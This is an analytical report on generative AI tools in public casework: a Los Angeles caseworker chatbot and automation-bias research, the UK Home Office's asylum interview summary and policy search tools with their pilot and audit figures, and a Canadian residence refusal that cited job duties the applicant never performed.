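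In *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, Chen, Esposito and colleagues describe a 14-week pilot with 61 caseworkers at six organisations in Los Angeles County. About 65% of those with access used the chatbot. They sent an average of 14 prompts each, or about one a week, and use declined over time. The heaviest users were at sites that took an active part in training and kept reminding staff about the tool.

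Forty percent of respondents were keen to recommend the chatbot to colleagues. Its Net Promoter Score, the share of keen recommenders minus the share of critics, was 11, so about 29% were critics. The evidence on whether the chatbot made the work less burdensome was inconclusive, partly because too few people answered the final survey.

Nava Labs' *Learning how caseworkers use our AI-powered chatbot* (2025) gives some reasons for the low use. Some caseworkers checked benefits only once or twice a month and forgot the chatbot existed. Others felt they already knew the answer or preferred official websites. Some feared passing on outdated rules and wanted to see a date on every answer. Those who used it liked its speed and listed sources, and some used it to double-check which documents a client needed.

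These habits affect how well the experiment's results apply to everyday use. In the experiment, every question came with a suggestion, including questions that caseworkers could have answered themselves, while in the pilot they chose when to ask the chatbot. A caseworker who asks only when she doesn't know the answer will mostly use it for hard questions, where even a mediocre chatbot helps. One who also double-checks familiar rules runs more of the risk seen on easy questions. Nevada's tool drafts a ruling after the hearing whether or not the referee needs help, so in this respect it is closer to the experiment than to the pilot.

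Chen and colleagues estimate that the chatbot improves caseworkers' accuracy by 40%. This figure almost certainly comes from the experiment alone, where suggestions raised the average score from 49% to 70%, a relative increase of 43%, although Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* attributes it to the experiment and the pilot together. The outcomes that Chen and colleagues list for the pilot concern use, satisfaction, burden and readability, not whether clients got correct advice. At the chatbot's 76% accuracy on open questions, the fitted line gives a relative increase of about 32%.

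They also write that the chatbot "prevents hallucinations" by using only approved sources and flagging questions outside its scope, but it still got 24% of the open questions wrong.

### Why earlier experiments found less automation bias

Public administration researchers have looked for automation bias in officials before and often found little. In experiments in the Netherlands, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc gave participants a prediction of how well a teacher would perform, along with evidence that contradicted it. They told some participants that an algorithm had made the prediction and others that a human expert had. They found no automation bias, and a later study with Dutch civil servants gave the same result.

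Their test for automation bias, however, was whether people followed an algorithm more than a human expert, so someone who followed bad advice equally from both would not count. Gosciak and colleagues compared people who received bad advice with people who received none. Both results can therefore be true. A wrong answer from a respected colleague might have misled the Los Angeles caseworkers just as badly, but the experiment did not test this.

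The Dutch participants also had the contradicting evidence in front of them, whereas the Los Angeles caseworkers had only their memory of the rules. A caseworker deciding a claim is in the same position as the Dutch participants if she reads the file, but if she reads only the draft, her position is closer to that of the Los Angeles caseworkers.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc did find another problem, which they call selective adherence. In their second study, participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person made no significant difference. The civil servants did not show this pattern. They took part soon after the childcare benefits scandal, which the researchers suggest had made them more alert to discrimination.

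The Los Angeles experiment can't settle whether caseworkers follow drafts selectively. Changing a client's age or gender made no significant difference to accuracy, but the team did not vary ethnicity, and everyone in the household was a US citizen in all but three of the 89 questions. Nationality and ethnicity were the characteristics that mattered in the Dutch scandal, and they matter at least as much in asylum cases.

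The results on easy questions seem harder to reconcile with *‘Just like I thought’*, in which Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen gave Dutch police officers recommendations from a mock predictive policing system. The officers followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition and did not trust the system blindly. If caseworkers behaved the same way, those who knew an easy rule should have rejected a wrong suggestion about it.

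The most likely explanation is that the caseworkers were less sure of themselves. Someone can pick the right answer out of four without being confident in it, and the caseworkers said that only about half of the questions resembled situations they met with clients. The police officers were judging matters closer to their daily work. If this is right, confidence in their own answer protects people from a wrong suggestion, and a caseworker who knows the rule but doubts herself can still be misled.

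*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), a review of earlier research, counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine relied on paid online workers doing unfamiliar tasks, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Evidence of automation bias was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks from their own work. The Los Angeles caseworkers fall between these two groups because they knew the programme, but many of the questions were unfamiliar and a wrong answer had no consequences for a client.

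Training may help too. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares participants from West Point, the US military academy, with the general public on an identification task. When an AI system gave wrong advice on easy items, the odds of following it were about 60% lower for West Point participants than for the public, though the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 80%. The comparison does not isolate the effect of training, because people who get into West Point differ from the public in other ways.

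Written explanations seem to help less than hoped. They had no effect on the police officers' trust. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), researchers added analyses written by a language model to an AI system's predictions of income and reoffending. The analyses did not significantly change participants' accuracy, how often they followed wrong predictions or how often they rejected correct ones. This is discouraging for drafting tools, because a draft ruling is mostly an explanation of the outcome it proposes.

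### From advising clients to deciding claims

Caseworkers in government agencies usually have more training on SNAP than these advisers and deal with fewer programmes. They should get more answers right on their own, so by the break-even calculation a tool has to be more accurate to be worth having. A chatbot that helps a nonprofit adviser with an unfamiliar programme could make a specialist less accurate.

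The caseworkers also read no case files. They answered questions about rules in well under a minute each, with nothing to look up. By contrast, a UK caseworker who doubts an interview summary can open the transcript, and a Nevada referee has heard the witnesses herself. In the experiment, 30% of caseworkers answered an easy question correctly despite a wrong suggestion. That figure is better evidence of what happens when a caseworker does not check a draft, either because she has no time or because it looks fine, and should not be used to estimate how often staff in those agencies catch errors.

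In one way, the test made mistakes easier to catch than they would be in a real draft, because the right answer was always on the screen as one of the options, next to the wrong suggestion. A caseworker reading a draft ruling that misstates why someone quit his job would not see the correct reason beside it.

Wrong advice from a nonprofit can also be harder to correct than a wrong agency decision. If a caseworker tells a client that she does not qualify for food assistance, the client may never apply. The agency then issues no written decision that she could appeal, and her case will not appear in any audit of denials.

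## United Kingdom: asylum interview summaries and policy search

The Home Office gives asylum caseworkers two AI tools. Asylum Case Summarisation condenses the transcript of an applicant's interview, and Asylum Policy Search answers questions about conditions in the applicant's country. Neither tool proposes an outcome or writes the decision letter. Unlike the participants in the Los Angeles experiment, UK caseworkers must also read the full transcript and the full country note, and the safety of the tools depends largely on whether they do.

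### What the tools produce

The interview summary is meant to help a caseworker get to know a case or return to one she has put aside. *An inspection of asylum casework*, by the UK's borders inspector (Tuckett, 2026), reports a July 2025 survey in which 73% of caseworkers said they always or often used the "interview-decide" model, where the person who interviews the applicant also decides the claim. Such a caseworker, like a Nevada referee, may notice that a summary contradicts what she heard, but a colleague who takes over the case has only the written file to go on.

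In the pilot, the summaries did not show where in the transcript each statement came from, because the designers had left out references to keep the software simpler. A caseworker who doubted a date had to search the transcript for it, and some users told the Home Office that the tool therefore saved them little time.

The caseworker types a question into the policy search tool, such as whether the police in a certain country protect women from violent husbands. The tool searches the Home Office's country notes and the department's answers to earlier information requests, then writes a reply. The notes already condense many outside reports, so the reply is a summary of a summary, and the caseworker has to open the full note before she relies on the reply.

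The Home Office has not named the model behind the tools in any published document. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (October 2026), an investigation by the campaign group Open Rights Group, identifies it as OpenAI's GPT-4o, which runs on Microsoft's cloud service. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and is well behind current models.

### How a wrong date can sink a claim

People who flee persecution often have little evidence apart from their own account, so many claims depend on whether the caseworker believes the applicant. The caseworker compares what the applicant said at different times and checks the account against any documents and the country notes. If there are inconsistencies, the caseworker may conclude that the applicant is not credible.

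The Independent newspaper describes a 2023 refusal in which the Home Office called the applicants' accounts "inconsistent and unsupported by documentary evidence". Judges also look closely at dates. In *UI-2025-004902*, the Upper Tribunal describes how a judge rejected a man's documents partly because he had not produced them soon after the dates on them.

In an invented case, a woman says in her interview that police detained her in March 2021, that she then hid at her aunt's house for a year, and that she flew out in April 2022. The summary puts the detention in March 2022, so she appears to claim that she spent a year in hiding within a single month. A caseworker who opens the transcript will see the mistake at once, but one who works from the summary may write in the refusal that her account contradicts itself.

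An omission can do the same damage. Suppose the woman also explained that she never complained about the detention because the officer responsible was the police chief's cousin. If the summary leaves this out, the caseworker cannot tell from it whether she gave a reason, and may find it implausible that she did not complain.

### The 2024 pilots

The Home Office tested each tool in a separate pair of its decision-making units, comparing caseworkers who had the tool with others who did not.

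| | Interview summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2024 | May–June and September–October | October–December |
| Caseworkers with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Caseworkers without it | 15 in each phase | 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Survey responses used | 26 | 39 |

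The 37-minute saving consists of about 12 minutes before the interview and 25 while writing the decision. Adding the two tools' savings gives the "hour per case" that the government has quoted for them together. But no caseworker in the pilots had both tools, so nobody has measured the combined saving.

The 23 minutes saved equal 32% of the time that caseworkers without the tool spent reviewing transcripts, which implies a fall from about 72 minutes to 49. Sam Illingworth, who writes the newsletter Slow AI, argues in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (2026) that the tool saves this time only to the extent that the summary replaces the transcript, because the time saved would otherwise be spent reviewing transcripts.

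This goes a little too far, because a caseworker may read a transcript once in full and return to it several times while writing the decision, and a summary could spare her some of those later searches. Some users described the summary as a refresher, which fits this account. The pilot did not separate the first reading from later ones, so its results don't show how much of the saving came from reading less. The Home Office needs to measure them separately if it wants to claim both that caseworkers read everything and that they save a third of their time.

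The times also came from caseworkers' own logs, whereas software timed the work in Colorado. The UK figures are better evidence than an opinion survey because a comparison group filled in the same logs. But the Home Office chose units that were available and does not report assigning caseworkers to the groups at random. A few fast readers among the 15 caseworkers without the summary tool could have noticeably changed the result.

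### The six people behind the 23%

The Home Office reported that 23% of users were "not fully confident" in the summaries, a figure critics have repeated since. Only 26 caseworkers answered the survey after the first phase, so the 23% probably represents six people. The other published percentages also match whole numbers of people out of 26: 65% would continue using the tool (17 people), 77% said it helped them understand a case quickly (20) and 42% said it gave the right amount of information (11). Another six caseworkers answered after the second phase, but the Home Office left out their answers because so few had responded.

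So the 23% is weak evidence about caseworkers in general, and it doesn't measure accuracy. A caseworker who is slightly wary of a summary will probably check it, as the Home Office wants. In Los Angeles, the larger problem was that caseworkers hardly noticed how often the suggestions were wrong.

The policy search survey had a higher response rate, 78% compared with 43%. Of its 39 respondents, 79% were confident that the tool represented the country notes accurately, and two people (5%) were not. Just over half wanted to keep using it. Some saw no advantage over searching the notes themselves.

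### The bad summaries that caseworkers never saw

Technical specialists reviewed every summary before the pilot's caseworkers received it. They removed the 9% they judged inaccurate or incomplete, and caseworkers handled those cases without the tool. If there were about as many summaries as logged cases, the specialists removed about 30.

The campaign group Foxglove obtained documents on the trial, and Computing's *Home Office AI tool for asylum decisions under fire* reported that the tool had produced "serious errors". The Home Office calls 9% a small proportion. Both descriptions are hard to assess without seeing the summaries, because the 9% could include both a missing job title and a missing account of torture.

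Removing these summaries protected the applicants in the pilot, but it also meant that caseworkers worked only with summaries a specialist had already approved. The pilot therefore could not show how often a caseworker would catch a wrong date, or how often a missing fact would cause a faulty decision.

The Home Office nevertheless concluded that the tool "did not impact on decision quality". It based this on a dip sample, a small selection of finished cases. Reviewers upheld a similar proportion of decisions from both groups, and none of the faults they found related to the tool. This result is expected because the faulty summaries had been removed first. Everyday use lacks this protection, since specialists check only a small fraction of the summaries.

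The Home Office also asked 11 caseworkers in interviews whether the summaries had influenced their decisions. None thought they had, or that they could. But people are bad at noticing when something they read earlier has anchored their judgment. A caseworker who reads in a summary that a woman was detained in March 2022, and then finds her account inconsistent, may remember spotting the inconsistency without the summary's help.

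### How large a test would have been needed

Even with the bad summaries left in, the pilot was too small to detect a harmful effect of moderate size. Suppose 5% of decisions are faulty without the tool and 8% are faulty with it. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, and accept a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. The number of decisions that reviewers must check in each group is then roughly

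n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates of faulty decisions. The 1.96 sets the false-alarm risk at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detection at 80%. Filling in the numbers gives

n = 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.0736) ÷ 0.0009 ≈ 1,055

A slightly more exact formula gives about 1,060 decisions per group, or 2,120 in total.

The summary pilot logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without it. If 5% of decisions were faulty, reviewers would expect about five among the 95, so few that one or two more by chance would hide a difference. Even if reviewers had checked every case, they would have had at most about a one-in-five chance of detecting a rise to 8%. Only a rise to around 14% would have been likely to show up. For policy search, with 270 and 214 cases, the rate would have had to reach about 12%. The dip sample covered only some of these cases,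 so the actual chance of detecting a rise was lower.

It is realistic to look for a rise in faulty decisions from 5% to 8%. According to Tuckett, the Home Office's routine checks in the year to October 2025 scored 186 of 3,040 asylum decisions (6%) as unsatisfactory and probably wrong. If 9% of summaries are bad, and a third of those each turn a sound decision into a faulty one, the rate of faulty decisions would rise by three percentage points.

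The number of decisions needed also depends on what counts as faulty. The Home Office scores decisions from 1 to 5. A score of 5 usually means at least one critical error and an outcome that is probably wrong. Scores of 3 and 4 also count as unsatisfactory because of significant or critical errors, but the outcome is probably right. If the researchers counted all three scores as faulty, the starting rate would be 46%, and they would need about 4,300 decisions per group to detect a three-percentage-point rise.

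The pilot evaluation does not define a "sustained" decision, so it is unclear which of these standards the reviewers applied. The scores are also unreliable. For the year to October 2025, the inspectors calculated that 54% of decisions were satisfactory, while the Home Office's analysis gave 62%, and nobody could reconcile the two figures.

The Home Office could have run a large enough test, since it already reviews about 3,000 decisions a year. If it had given the summary tool to half of its units first and recorded who used it, those reviews could have produced the two groups within a year, although differences between units would have required a somewhat larger sample. Giving the tool to everyone left no comparison group. The Home Office can still compare decisions before and after the rollout, but the Colorado trial shows how misleading that can be.

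### From pilot to every caseworker

The policy search tool reached every decision-making unit by July 2025. The Home Office planned to launch the summary tool in January 2026 but launched it on 27 April.

The pilot evaluation had recommended fixing the known limitations before a full rollout, monitoring accuracy continuously in the early stages, and running a full evaluation afterwards. On the day of the launch, the monitoring was still being planned. Norris told Parliament in his written answer that the tool had become operational and that the approach to evaluation and feedback "is being set out".

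Open Rights Group has used official statistics to question whether the tools save time. According to EIN's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, the Home Office made about 42% fewer initial decisions per month in the months from April 2026 than in the same period of 2025. The average time between interview and decision rose by 29%.

These figures don't show that the summary tool failed, but they don't support what ministers have said about it either. The number of people waiting for an initial decision halved in the year to June 2026, so caseworkers had fewer claims to decide, and the claims left at the end of a backlog may be harder. Most applicants would not notice if the tool saved 23 minutes on a case that waits for months.

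### What 45 failures among 203 summaries mean

Between April and July 2026, after the tool's launch, Home Office specialists checked 203 of its summaries. They passed 139 and failed 45. The published figures do not account for the other 19. Open Rights Group obtained the results through freedom of information requests, parliamentary questions and ministers' letters.

Any summary that fails, or that a specialist flags, goes to a second review, where reviewers failed 30 of 56. EIN quotes Open Rights Group's conclusion that "22% and 15% of sampled summaries" were unfit for use across the two stages. These figures are 45 ÷ 203 and 30 ÷ 203. The two sets of summaries overlap, so the percentages can't be added.

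The 15% is the better estimate of confirmed failures, and the 22% is the share of summaries that the first reviewer failed. If all 45 first-stage failures went to the second review, at least 15 of them did not fail again. Specialists evidently disagree about what makes a summary acceptable.

Illingworth explains that only two of the five criteria on the Home Office's marking form can make a summary fail. A summary fails if it is "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or scores low for factual consistency, so a rambling summary with no errors could still fail. Open Rights Group found that factual errors or misrepresentations were often the reason for failure, according to a WIRED report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026).

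On the form, specialists also score whether the summary left out the most important facts from the interview, under "relevance", but a bad score there cannot fail the summary. This is an odd rule for a tool that is meant to leave out only what can safely be omitted. In the example above, a specialist could pass the summary that omitted the police chief's cousin if everything in it was true and it gave a useful overview. A specialist might also fail it as useless, so the test does not ignore omissions altogether.

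This makes it hard to compare the new results with the pilot's 9%. The pilot's specialists removed summaries for missing information, which is not a reason to fail a summary on the new form. Specialists can now fail a summary for being unhelpful, a reason that does not appear in the published description of the pilot. The tool may have become worse, or the specialists may be applying a different standard.

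### The uncertainty in the sample

If the specialists picked the 203 summaries at random, the true first-stage failure rate is plausibly between 17% and 28%, compared with 22% in the sample. The true rate of confirmed failures would be between about 10% and 20%.

The first-stage rate is higher than the pilot's 9% by more than chance can explain. The gap between 9% and 15% is less certain. If the pilot's figure came from roughly 330 summaries, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in twenty. The 19 unexplained summaries add further doubt, because the first-stage rate would be 32% if all of them were failures.

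All of this assumes that the sample was random, which the published accounts do not establish. Open Rights Group calls the checks "dip sampling", a term that can mean anything from a random draw to a few files picked haphazardly. The sample would be misleading if, for example, the specialists mostly checked complicated interviews or those from the first weeks after the launch.

Summaries that caseworkers complained about can account for only a small part of the failure rate. The inbox for reporting bad summaries received seven reports in four months. Even if all seven reported summaries were in the sample and failed, 38 of the other 196 (19%) would still have failed.

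The sample is also too small to show whether the tool works equally well for everyone. Suppose a nationality accounts for a tenth of the sample, or about 20 summaries, and three of them fail. The true failure rate for that group could be anywhere from about 5% to 36%. The pilot found no significant difference in outcomes for the most common nationality, but the Home Office acknowledged that the pilot's numbers were also too small to test other characteristics fully. The model seems more likely to make errors when it summarises an interview held through an interpreter in a less common language, and such interviews will be rare in any sample of 203.

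### Did specialists check 0.3% of summaries?

Open Rights Group states that specialists checked "just 0.3% of total generated summaries between April-July". This percentage is based on the same 203 summaries and an estimated total. The Home Office handles an average of 17,515 cases a month, or about 70,000 in four months, and 203 is 0.3% of 70,000. The Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries the tool produced.

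The estimate of 70,000 is probably too high. The tool went live on 27 April, so the period covers about three months, not four. Caseworkers also finish fewer claims than this figure suggests. The UK recorded 160,077 asylum outcomes in 2025, according to the Asylum Information Database's *Regular procedure*, but almost 25,000 were withdrawn claims or administrative closures. That leaves about 11,300 a month, or 34,000 in three months. On that basis, specialists checked 0.6% of summaries. If decisions then fell by 42%, as Open Rights Group reports, the three-month total would be about 20,000 and the share checked would be 1%.

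The true share may be outside this range, because the tool can summarise an interview months before anyone decides the claim. But Open Rights Group's own figure for the fall in decisions implies that its 0.3% is too low.

The share of summaries sampled hardly affects the accuracy of the failure rate, because a random sample of 203 gives nearly the same margin of error whether it comes from 20,000 summaries or 70,000. For an individual applicant, the share is roughly the chance that a specialist looked at the summary in her file, which was about 1% if there were 20,000 summaries and 0.3% if there were 70,000. If the sample was representative, a 15% failure rate means 3,000 unfit summaries out of 20,000, or over 10,000 out of 70,000.

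Caseworkers reported seven errors. Illingworth points out that people under-report through any voluntary channel, so reports to the inbox are weak evidence of the summaries' quality. Some caseworkers may have spotted an error and relied on the transcript without reporting it. Others may have missed errors. Nobody outside the Home Office can tell how often each of these happened, and the Home Office may not know either.

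### Notice, correction and quality checks

The Home Office does not tell applicants that it used AI on their claims, as Anna Turley, who succeeded Norris as asylum minister, confirmed in a letter in August 2026. Applicants can correct the record of their interview, but they never see the summary. Open Rights Group wants the Home Office to suspend both tools. According to a legal opinion the group commissioned, not telling applicants is likely to be unlawful.

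In reply, the Home Office repeats that people decide the claims. Newswav's *Home Office use of AI in asylum cases could be unlawful* quotes a spokesperson who said in March that "AI will not decide asylum claims" and that the tools support trained officials. This doesn't answer the complaint, which concerns what those officials read before they decide.

A better defence would be that the summary is just a reading aid, but this works only if caseworkers read the whole transcript. The transcript is the evidence, and the applicant can already correct it, so a caseworker who reads all of it doesn't need her to correct the summary too. Showing her the summary would also take time and often a translator. But if a substantial number of caseworkers don't read the whole transcript, the applicant is the person best placed to notice an omission, since she knows what she said. Her lawyer could check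 the short summary with her in far less time than an appeal takes.

The Home Office relies on its quality checks to make sure that caseworkers read everything. Norris told Parliament that its reviewers ask whether the caseworker considered all the documents. But according to Illingworth, the compulsory monthly check does not cover the summary. A reviewer who compares the decision with the transcript could still notice a wrong date, but if the summary was correct, she can't easily tell that the caseworker skipped the transcript. The check also reaches few cases, because the Home Office has lowered its target for routine sampling from 3.5% of decisions to 2%.

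Open Rights Group goes further and says that the summaries have no quality assurance, which seems to conflict with its own account of 203 checks by specialists. It would be more accurate to say that no specialist has to approve a summary before a caseworker uses it, as happened in the pilot.

Its criticism of policy search is better founded. In April 2026, Norris told Parliament that specialists were still testing that tool with the Home Office's country policy team. Turley confirmed that the testing had ended by August. Country notes change, so an answer that was right in April can be wrong by autumn, and a search tool needs continued testing even if the model stays the same.

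A case from July 2026 shows what can happen when nobody checks a cited source. The Home Office had refused a Moroccan woman who feared that her husband would kill her, citing a country note (CPIN) from July 2021 that supposedly showed that Morocco protected women in her position. The Law Platform's *UK judge questions Home Office's alleged AI use* reports that neither the judge nor the Home Office's own country policy team could find the note. The judge concluded that "it appears that no such CPIN has ever existed".

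The judge suspected that AI had invented the note, but the published reports do not establish which tool, if any, was responsible. The error may have come from policy search, an unapproved chatbot, or a caseworker using no software at all. In each case, the requirement to open the full note would have prevented the error, because the caseworker would have found that the note did not exist. At least one official therefore signed a refusal without checking the main source for it, although the Home Office says that caseworkers always read the evidence.

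### What the Home Office has kept back

Neither asylum tool is on the government's public register of algorithms that departments use in decisions. The Home Office has one entry, for visitor visas. According to Illingworth, the Home Office says that work on the tools began before registration became compulsory, and that it is now completing the records retrospectively. But Illingworth also notes that the public bodies in charge of courts, prosecutions and school inspections have already listed similar tools, so the task is unlikely to be very difficult.

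The Home Office has not published the prompt, the instruction that determines what the model includes in a summary. This is probably the most useful document still missing. If the instruction is to include "key events", with no mention of the applicant's reasons for them, outsiders could predict which facts the summaries will tend to leave out. The Home Office has released its data protection assessments only with parts blacked out.

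In June 2026, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) ruled in *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (2026) that the Home Office could withhold material about the pilot evaluation because it concerned the formulation of policy and included information given in confidence. The ICO is now investigating the Home Office's refusal to tell Open Rights Group how staff use the tools and what training they received.

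Open Rights Group also asked about an independent audit. The Home Office has no plans for one because the tools are "still in early deployment and iteration". But every asylum caseworker already has them, and in its own evaluation, the Home Office singled out the early stages of a rollout as the time for close monitoring.

### The borders inspector

The Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, John Tuckett, published his report on asylum casework in June 2026. His inspectors gathered evidence between June and December 2025, before the summary tool launched, so the report's coverage of AI is mainly about policy search. He found that the policy search tool varied in effectiveness and reliability, and that awareness of it was low. Managers blamed this on Microsoft's Copilot arriving at the same time.

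In the inspectors' survey, 95 of 252 caseworkers (38%) had used policy search and six had used the summary tool. The survey closed in early August 2025, only weeks after policy search had reached every unit. Of those who gave a view, 55 agreed that AI tools had made them more productive and 38 disagreed. The question covered all AI tools together, so the answers can't be compared directly with the 37 minutes from the pilot.

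The most worrying finding is that some staff have used AI tools other than the two official ones. In the same survey, 38 respondents (15%) said they had done so, and most of these 38 had also used policy search. The Home Office does not permit Copilot in asylum interviews or decisions, but inspectors found evidence that staff had used Copilot and ChatGPT inappropriately in both interviews and decision letters. Managers told the inspectors that they had dealt with these cases. The evaluations and specialist checks of the official tools do not cover this use, and a general chatbot that writes a decision letter has far more influence than a model that summarises an interview.

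The report also gives reasons to doubt that caseworkers always read everything. In the survey, 84% said that senior managers put quantity first, and 86% disagreed that their targets were at the right level. The Home Office raised productivity targets in July 2025 although none of its main units was meeting the target for quality. Caseworkers typically left after about 11 months. A new recruit who is behind on targets and has a fluent summary has a strong incentive to skim the other 50 pages.

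Some information never reaches the transcript. In 2023 the Home Office introduced a two-hour limit on interviews, which it has since relaxed. Inspectors found that some interviewers asked applicants to keep their answers short and did not explore important facts. An accurate summary of such an interview can still lack the detail that would have supported the claim. The time that summaries save would arguably be better spent on interviewing.

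Tuckett made three recommendations that were not specific to AI, about management culture, decision quality and learning from mistakes. He noted a Home Office plan to describe decisions with scores of 3 and 4 as "correct decisions with errors" in its public figures. If future evaluations of the tools use that label, a summary that put false statements into an applicant's refusal could count as harmless, as long as a reviewer thought the refusal was probably right.

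According to Bot Mutiny, WIRED reported in October 2026 that the inspector's office was considering an investigation of the tools and had asked Open Rights Group for more information. The office said it could not confirm any topic before publishing its annual inspection priorities. It has announced no inspection of the tools so far.

The Home Office told WIRED that it regularly monitors the tools' performance and had committed to publishing updated evaluations of the rollout, but the report gives no date for them. The software may have changed by the time they appear. WIRED says the tools use GPT-4, which OpenAI told WIRED it would retire in January, while Open Rights Group's report says they use the later GPT-4o. If the Home Office has to switch to a newer model, the summaries will probably improve, but the results from the 203 checks will no longer apply to the tool caseworkers use.

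## Canada: a residence refusal that cited invented job duties

In late February 2026, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) refused permanent residence to Kémy Adé, a French health scientist, citing job duties she had never performed. The refusal letter ended with a notice that generative AI had supported the processing of her application. UK asylum applicants do not get such a notice. IRCC has not disclosed what the model wrote in her case, but it was most likely the description of her job.

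### The application and the letter

*When AI gets it wrong* (Powell, 2026) reports that Adé has a doctorate in the immunology of ageing from the Sorbonne and was a postdoctoral research fellow and guest teacher at McMaster University. The Toronto Star broke the story in March, and the other published accounts rely on its report. The fullest retelling is Peoples Gazette's *Canada rejects Nigerian’s permanent residence application* (2026), which misstates her nationality in the headline.

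The department wrote that her duties did not match the Canadian work experience she was claiming. It listed those duties as "wiring and assembling control circuits, building control and robot panels, programming and troubleshooting", but her application contained nothing of the kind.

The job description in the letter was false, but the officer could have found that out only by opening Adé's documents. The reasoning based on it was sound, because someone who builds robot panels does not have a health scientist's work experience. An officer who checked only whether the reasons made sense would have approved them.

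The notice also said that an officer had verified all generated content and that generative AI had not made or recommended the decision, according to the Star's account, which haroldbasset quotes in *Canada's Immigration Rejected Applicant Based On AI-Invented Job Duties*, a post on the technology site Slashdot. Adé's lawyer, Luka Vukelic, said he could not comprehend how any human being could have made the decision. The department replied that a human officer had decided the case and that generative AI had played no role in the decision-making.

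If the model did write the job description, that reply is true only in a narrow sense. The officer had to compare Adé's duties with the experience she claimed, and the wrong duties left him little to decide.

Vukelic asked the department to reconsider, and it reopened the file. There is no public report of the outcome.

### Fabrication, wrong code or mixed-up file

Vukelic believes that the software "hallucinated my client's job description". He may be right. The letter described the wrong job, and the department used generative AI somewhere in the process, but the published facts do not prove that the AI produced the error. Vukelic himself said he would love to see what the officer saw.

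A model that had read Adé's documents would be more likely to invent a laboratory technique than a robot panel. The fabrication is easier to explain if the model never received her employment letter, for example because the software could not read a scanned page, and made up a job instead.

The immigration advice site Moving2Canada offers another explanation, that the department used a completely different occupation code from the one Adé had entered. Applicants give a code from Canada's National Occupational Classification, and officers check whether their duties fit it. The site acknowledges that it may be missing information. The phrase "robot panels" is also slight evidence against this explanation, because it sounds more like one employer's description of a job than an entry in a national classification.

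The duties may instead belong to another applicant, whose employment letter ended up in Adé's file or in the text that an officer gave the model. This explanation best fits the odd, specific wording. If so, the model could have summarised the letter without error, and the department would have sent Adé another person's work history.

IRCC could find the cause of the error by comparing the generated text with the documents given to the model. The remedy depends on the cause, because a better model would not stop an officer from uploading the wrong letter. The comparison would also show how the officer verified the summary. An officer who opened Adé's own employment letter would have seen the error, whatever its cause. But if another person's letter was in her file, he may have honestly checked the summary against that letter.

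### What the department said about generative AI

IRCC's *Question Period Note* (2024), a September briefing for the minister, states that the department does not allow generative AI tools such as ChatGPT "in support of decision-making on client applications".

A narrower answer to Parliament that November, reproduced by openparliament.ca (2024), ruled out "external" generative AI tools but not internal ones. The department also disclosed that it had drafted guidance on using generative AI in application processing. Staff could already use ChatGPT and Copilot for emails, translation and presentations, as long as they entered no personal information.

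IRCC's *Question Period Note* (2026) is dated 12 February, about two weeks before Adé's refusal. It repeats the 2024 ban almost word for word, then lists "generative AI for creating summaries" among the technologies in use. It also describes IRCC Assistant (Beta), an internal chatbot launched in early 2026 to help staff with writing, editing, summarising and analysis. The timing would fit Adé's case, but no published evidence connects the chatbot to it.

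The ban and the summaries are compatible only if summarising an application is not part of deciding it. IRCC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, published the same month, classes "creating summaries" and "producing documents" as low-risk administrative tasks outside the decision-making process. That may be reasonable for the minutes of a meeting, but it makes little sense for a summary of an applicant's work experience, which is often what the officer has to judge.

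In the strategy, the department also promises to label AI output as coming from a specific system and to validate it rigorously against reliable sources. The department partly kept the labelling promise by including a notice in Adé's letter, although published accounts of the notice do not name a system. If the model wrote the job description, the department broke its promise to validate the output.

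IRCC did not change its position after the Star's report. It told New Canadian Media, for the article *Canada says a human always decides your visa*, that officers may not use generative AI when deciding an application. Canada's refugee tribunal, the Immigration and Refugee Board (IRB), has a stricter rule. According to an IRB notice, the board's internal policies prohibit staff from using AI when "preparing and deciding cases", so they also cover the preparatory work that IRCC's policy leaves out.

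### Chinook and the Haghshenas ruling

The closest court rulings concern Chinook, an older tool that IRCC developed in 2018 to handle a growing number of temporary visa applications. But Adé applied for permanent residence, and no published account suggests that Chinook was used in her case.

Chinook is a tool based on Microsoft Excel that arranges information from the department's case system in columns, such as age and marital status, so that an officer can review it more easily. It also has a module that offers ready-made reasons for refusal, which the officer can adapt to the applicant. IRCC says that Chinook contains no AI and neither makes nor recommends decisions.

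A ready-made reason may fit the applicant poorly, but people wrote it in advance and others can inspect the full list. A language model writes new sentences for each case, including factual claims that nobody has checked.

In *Haghshenas v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2023), the Federal Court considered the case of Majid Haghshenas, an Iranian who wanted a work permit to start a business installing lifts and escalators. An officer in Ankara refused him, noting, among other things, that his business plan projected first-year profits of over $540,000 without evidence of any clients. Haghshenas argued that the decision was based on artificial intelligence in the form of Chinook.

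Justice Henry Brown rejected this argument. The evidence was that a visa officer had made the decision, although with "input assembled by artificial intelligence". The court had to judge whether the decision was reasonable in light of the record, "whether or not artificial intelligence was used".

Brown's description of Chinook as AI conflicts with the department's account, and the case did not involve machine-written facts. The officer objected to things in the business plan. The ruling is therefore weak evidence that a court would accept a refusal like Adé's.

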